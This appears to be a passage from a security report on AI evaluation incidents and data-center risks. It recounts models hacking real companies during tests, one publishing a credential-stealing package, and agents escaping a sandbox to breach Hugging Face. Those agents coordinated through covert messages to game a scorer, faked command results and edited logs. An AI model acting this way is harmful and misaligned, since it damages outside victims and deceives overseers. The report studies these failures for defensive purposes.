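### A sealed test environment that was open

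Before releasing a model, AI developers test how well it can break into computers. They do this in a *sandbox*, an enclosed environment meant to keep software from affecting anything outside. They usually turn off the safeguards that customers' version will have, to measure the model's full ability. If an outside firm provides the sandbox, the developer relies on that firm to contain an unusually dangerous version of the model.

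Irregular, an Israeli security firm, provided environments for cybersecurity evaluations to Anthropic, Meta and Google. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an exercise in which the model has to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew. When a model came across real companies, it mostly treated them as part of the exercise.

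Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had entered real systems, at three organizations. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was real but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison of the models.

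The table compares the three developers.

| Developer | What its model entered | How the developer found out | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three organizations, from April | Its own review, which began on July 23 | Anthropic's announcement of July 30 |
| Meta | One company, whose internal systems the model reportedly altered | Irregular told it | Meta's confirmation on August 5, after a report in The Information |
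| Google | Three companies, in May | Irregular told it in late July | Google's confirmation in September, after a report in The Wall Street Journal |

*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Irregular replied that this was the same fault Anthropic had disclosed, and that no model had escaped from a sandbox. *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that, according to Google, Gemini guessed a password in one case and used login details it found online in the other two. Google says the model stopped each time.

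ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* describes a separate incident involving OpenAI models in Irregular's environment, which OpenAI reported on August 4. The Irish Times also links Irregular to the Hugging Face breach, but according to OpenAI's own report, that breach happened in its internal research environment. The newspaper has probably confused the two incidents.

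The contractor's network boundary failed. Attestation would probably not have revealed the fault, since a machine can run exactly the approved software and still have an open connection. A much simpler check, trying to reach an outside address from inside every test machine before the test, would have found it. Anthropic lists such validation, along with live monitoring of the logs, among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. NIST's supplier guide, SP 800-161, recommends that buyers keep checking their suppliers, but no developer appears to have found this fault before late July.

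Random audits would have been a poor substitute. With only six such runs in 141,006, a reviewer who read 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have had about a 12 percent chance of seeing any of them. Sampling works well for catching a cheat who has to break the rules often, but it is likely to miss a rare accident, even one with serious consequences.

Irregular seems to have learned of the fault from a customer. Anthropic notified it on July 27, and ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular told all affected developers in late July. The two victims Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything. Google made sure its three victims knew, but saw no need to tell the public because the model had done no damage. A contractual duty to report incidents covers only those the contractor has noticed, so the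 model owner in the running example also needs the right to test the boundary itself.

### Agents as insiders

In July 2026, a large group of *agents* (models that use software tools to work through a task on their own) broke out of OpenAI's research environment and into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. Nobody had left an open route for them. The breach supports Guo and Tomlinson's classification of agents as insiders because, like a dishonest employee, the agents began with access they needed for their work.

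According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents' machines had no direct internet connection but could fetch software packages from an internal store, for which many jobs shared one password. Agents found they could also leave files there for one another and used the store as a message board. Later they exploited flaws in the store's software to reach the internet. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

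The agents mostly joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it and cheat on the test. This finding comes from an investigation by the research organizations METR and Redwood Research, which Greenblatt (2026) summarizes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

OpenAI had several chances to intervene before the attack on Hugging Face's servers began on July 11.

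| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Left messages in the store and reached the internet | An internal team saw the messages and the forbidden internet access | Its report describes no response at that time |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator rights over the store | An alert about scanning inside the network | On-call staff traced it to the test and advised that stopping was not required |
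| July 4–5 | Overloaded the store until it failed | An alert, then evidence of an unauthorized administrator-level takeover | Took the store offline, closed the known routes and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 8–13 | Set up a new message board, found another flaw and entered Hugging Face | Its report mentions no alert | None |
| July 19–20 | Took over part of OpenAI's own cloud systems | An alert about unusual account activity | Stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face |

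The sensors worked better than the people interpreting their alerts. On June 27 the responders recognized that agents were using the store as a message board and as a route into the network, but they let the test continue. In early July, leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board either. A rule that staff must stop a job unless they can explain the alert might have fixed this, while more sensors would not have. OpenAI has since adopted such a rule. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

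Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and disclosed it on July 16, without naming OpenAI. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its data were affected. On July 20 OpenAI compared the login details its agents had collected with those Hugging Face had already replaced, and found matches. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The connection became clear only when the two companies compared their separate records.

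The agents also interfered with the records. Greenblatt reports that more than 7 percent of about 1,300 transcripts contained false results, because agents had found a way to run one command while appearing to run another. The examples were crude tests that a reader would easily spot. Agents also edited some activity logs they could reach, but not the source of the transcripts the investigators used. Keeping that main record elsewhere protected it from later edits, but the false results were in it from the start, and a hash-chained log would have preserved them too. Detecting them requires a sensor the agent does not control, such as one on the host that records which commands actually run.

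OpenAI is now expanding its monitoring of *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a model produces before it acts. OpenAI says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI made the claim in hindsight and nobody outside the company has confirmed it. In the running example, such monitoring would also require the model owner to inspect reasoning about the hospital's patients, and the foreign operator could not do it without the model owner's help.

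The account of the missed alerts also depends on what OpenAI disclosed. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited the outside investigation to July 7 to 13. This left out the alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19. According to Greenblatt, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation was also out of scope. METR (2026) adds that OpenAI supplied a more comprehensive set of transcripts in mid-August, after the investigators pointed out gaps. An outside investigator who gets all the evidence from the operator can't tell whether anything is still missing.

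Ordinary controls would have helped against the agents. NIST's SP 800-53 includes controls for limiting each user to the access a task requires (AC-6) and for managing traffic at a system's boundaries (SC-7). The password shared by many jobs fit poorly with AC-6, and OpenAI removed it from new jobs after the July 5 alert. The package store was part of the boundary because it could connect to the outside, so it needed as much protection as a firewall.

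By July 23, OpenAI had recorded all jobs using the family of models responsible for the incident as shut down. On July 29, it found another version from that family still running. OpenAI had missed it for six days despite having every reason to find it. A verifier should therefore expect honest operators to leave some jobs out of their declarations by accident, and dishonest operators to claim that deliberate omissions were accidents.

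### Poisoned packages and models

AI companies build their software from thousands of packages written by others, and many also start from downloaded models. Guo and Tomlinson cite two attacks on this supply. In December 2022, attackers inserted a malicious component called torchtriton into a test version of PyTorch, a software library that much of the AI industry uses. In 2024, a criminal group called NullBulge planted malicious code in repositories on Hugging Face and GitHub. By May 2026, the security firm HiddenLayer had found a fake copy of an OpenAI privacy tool on Hugging Face that installed information-stealing software on Windows computers.

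The package that Mythos 5 published also belongs in this list, although its author was a model. It was online for about an hour before the registry's security system removed it, and in that time 15 real systems ran it. One was a security company's scanner that examined new packages for malware. Anthropic believes the scanner treated packages from the registry as safe to install. Code hidden in the package sent the company's login details to a collection point, and the model used them to reach more of the company's systems. Anthropic did not learn of the attack until July.

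According to OpenAI, its agents put their own program into the internal store under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine had run it. Companies set up internal stores partly to avoid downloading directly from the internet, so a compromised store is especially dangerous. A machine that requests programs by fingerprint, not just by name, would reject the substitute. Attestation would also help, because the substitute would not match the reference values. Neither check would catch a package that was already malicious when somebody approved it.

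A supplier can also expose a model without altering any software. In April 2026, Anthropic was investigating a report that an unauthorized group had used Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor's environment (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*). Only selected organizations were supposed to have the model. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* (2026) traces the incident to a chain of breaches at suppliers. One of them was LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to AI models and was allegedly breached because of fake security credentials from one of its own suppliers. Some of this is unproven, but if it is right, the weak point was a company several contracts away from Anthropic, which Anthropic may never have assessed.

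### Firmware and management controllers

The public evidence on firmware is mostly of flaws that researchers found before any known attack used them. Guo and Tomlinson list several kinds in baseboard management controllers, including leaked passwords, full remote access through insecure interfaces, and ways to move from the controller into the server. They also note that someone who rents a whole physical server may get enough access to attack the firmware that starts it. The altered firmware could remain when the operator rents the server to the next tenant.

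Attackers have exploited at least one controller flaw. In March 2025 the security firm Eclypsium disclosed a way to bypass the login of MegaRAC, controller software that AMI supplies to many server makers. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. The catalog does not name victims, so the entry is not evidence that anyone attacked an AI data center this way. But the flaw affected products from many server makers, so a buyer that chose two brands for safety might have received it in both.

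In September 2025 another firm, Binarly, described two flaws in controllers from the server maker Super Micro that could let someone with administrator rights install altered firmware that still passed the signature check. This matters in the running example because the administrators work for the operator, which the model owner distrusts. An ordinary company might not worry much about the flaws, because it trusts its own administrators.

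ETSI's platform specification requires secure boot, which relies on signature checks of this kind and would offer little protection if the check were faulty. The model owner could require each server to report its controller's firmware version and fingerprint, and refuse the decryption key to servers with known flaws. A component separate from the controller would have to produce that report, because altered firmware could misreport its own version, as well as the controller's power readings.

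### Shared buildings

In *colocation*, several companies rent racks in one building and share its power, cooling and network connections. A September 2026 article, excerpted on Drudge Retort, warns about American and Chinese companies leasing space under the same roof, sometimes one rack apart. According to the article, colocation accounts for more than 90 percent of public data centers and roughly a fifth of the world's computing capacity. These figures are unconfirmed, and the first depends heavily on what "public" means. If it excludes the data centers that large technology companies build for themselves, colocation would make up most of the rest almost by definition, and the second figure would be more informative.

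The article describes one actual incident. In 2024 US officials shut down a Chinese-owned cryptocurrency mine near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming because they feared that China could use it to spy on the base. The shutdown was a precaution prompted by the mine's location. The case involved no known spying and no tenant who tampered with a neighbor's servers.

The other dangers in the article are possibilities. A tenant or repair technician could plant a listening device near a rack, or replace a part with an altered one. There appears to be no public case of this in an AI data center, but that is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. The laboratory attacks on server memory suggest that such a device could be cheap and effective, and it might go unnoticed for years.

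WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's guide for developers and operators, recommends putting tenants and building controls on separate networks and running background checks on contractors with privileged access. These measures depend on the operator, so a model owner in a shared building has more reason to rent its own locked cage and to insist on an escort for any technician working on its racks.

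### Damage to the site

In March 2026, drones directly hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to WilmerHale. The attacks involved no deception, and encryption and attestation cannot prevent this kind of physical damage. WilmerHale advises operators to protect or move exposed cooling and generator equipment, and to check whether their insurance excludes acts of war.

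Amazon permanently lost data that was kept in a single zone. The usual remedy is to keep a second copy elsewhere, and SP 800-53 calls for an alternate storage site (CP-6) at the moderate baseline. This is sensible for patient records, but copying model weights also raises the risk of theft, because each additional copy gives thieves another building to attack, possibly with a different operator and host government.

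A strike could also destroy evidence. In Cankaya's design, the operator stores the traffic and the rival government holds only fingerprints of it. If a drone destroyed the storage hall, the operator could no longer answer any challenge about past traffic, and the rival government couldn't be sure whether the lost records were incriminating. The two sides would need to agree beforehand to keep an encrypted second copy at another site.

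Attackers can cause physical damage through software as well. WilmerHale reports that in October 2026 attackers took over the refrigeration controllers of hundreds of French supermarkets, which had to throw away stock. A data center's cooling can be attacked in the same way, and under IEC 62443 the operator decides how well to protect it.

### How the incidents came to light

Most of the test incidents became public through a chain of events that began when Hugging Face noticed intruders and disclosed the breach. OpenAI then discovered and disclosed its own role, which prompted Anthropic to search its records. That search alerted Irregular, which informed other developers. Meta and Google confirmed their cases only after journalists had reported them. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, several of the other incidents might still be unknown.

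Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these incidents. The closest figure is Anthropic's six runs in 141,006, but it covers one company's security tests, not the normal work of a data center. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident, so even that count was not final. The Anthropic, Meta and Google cases also share a cause, so counting them as three independent failures would exaggerate how often contractors fail. But the collection may also omit many incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of agent misbehavior across all major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, which would provide better numbers, at least for companies that took part.

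The sample also leaves out the parties that a treaty verifier would worry about most. None of these cases comes from a state-run data center or from an operator whose government ordered it to keep quiet. Nobody has reported that an operator in these cases knowingly falsified its records, or that a chip maker knowingly built in a back door. The closest case to deliberate deception of an inspector is the chip smuggling case with the replica servers, which is still an allegation.
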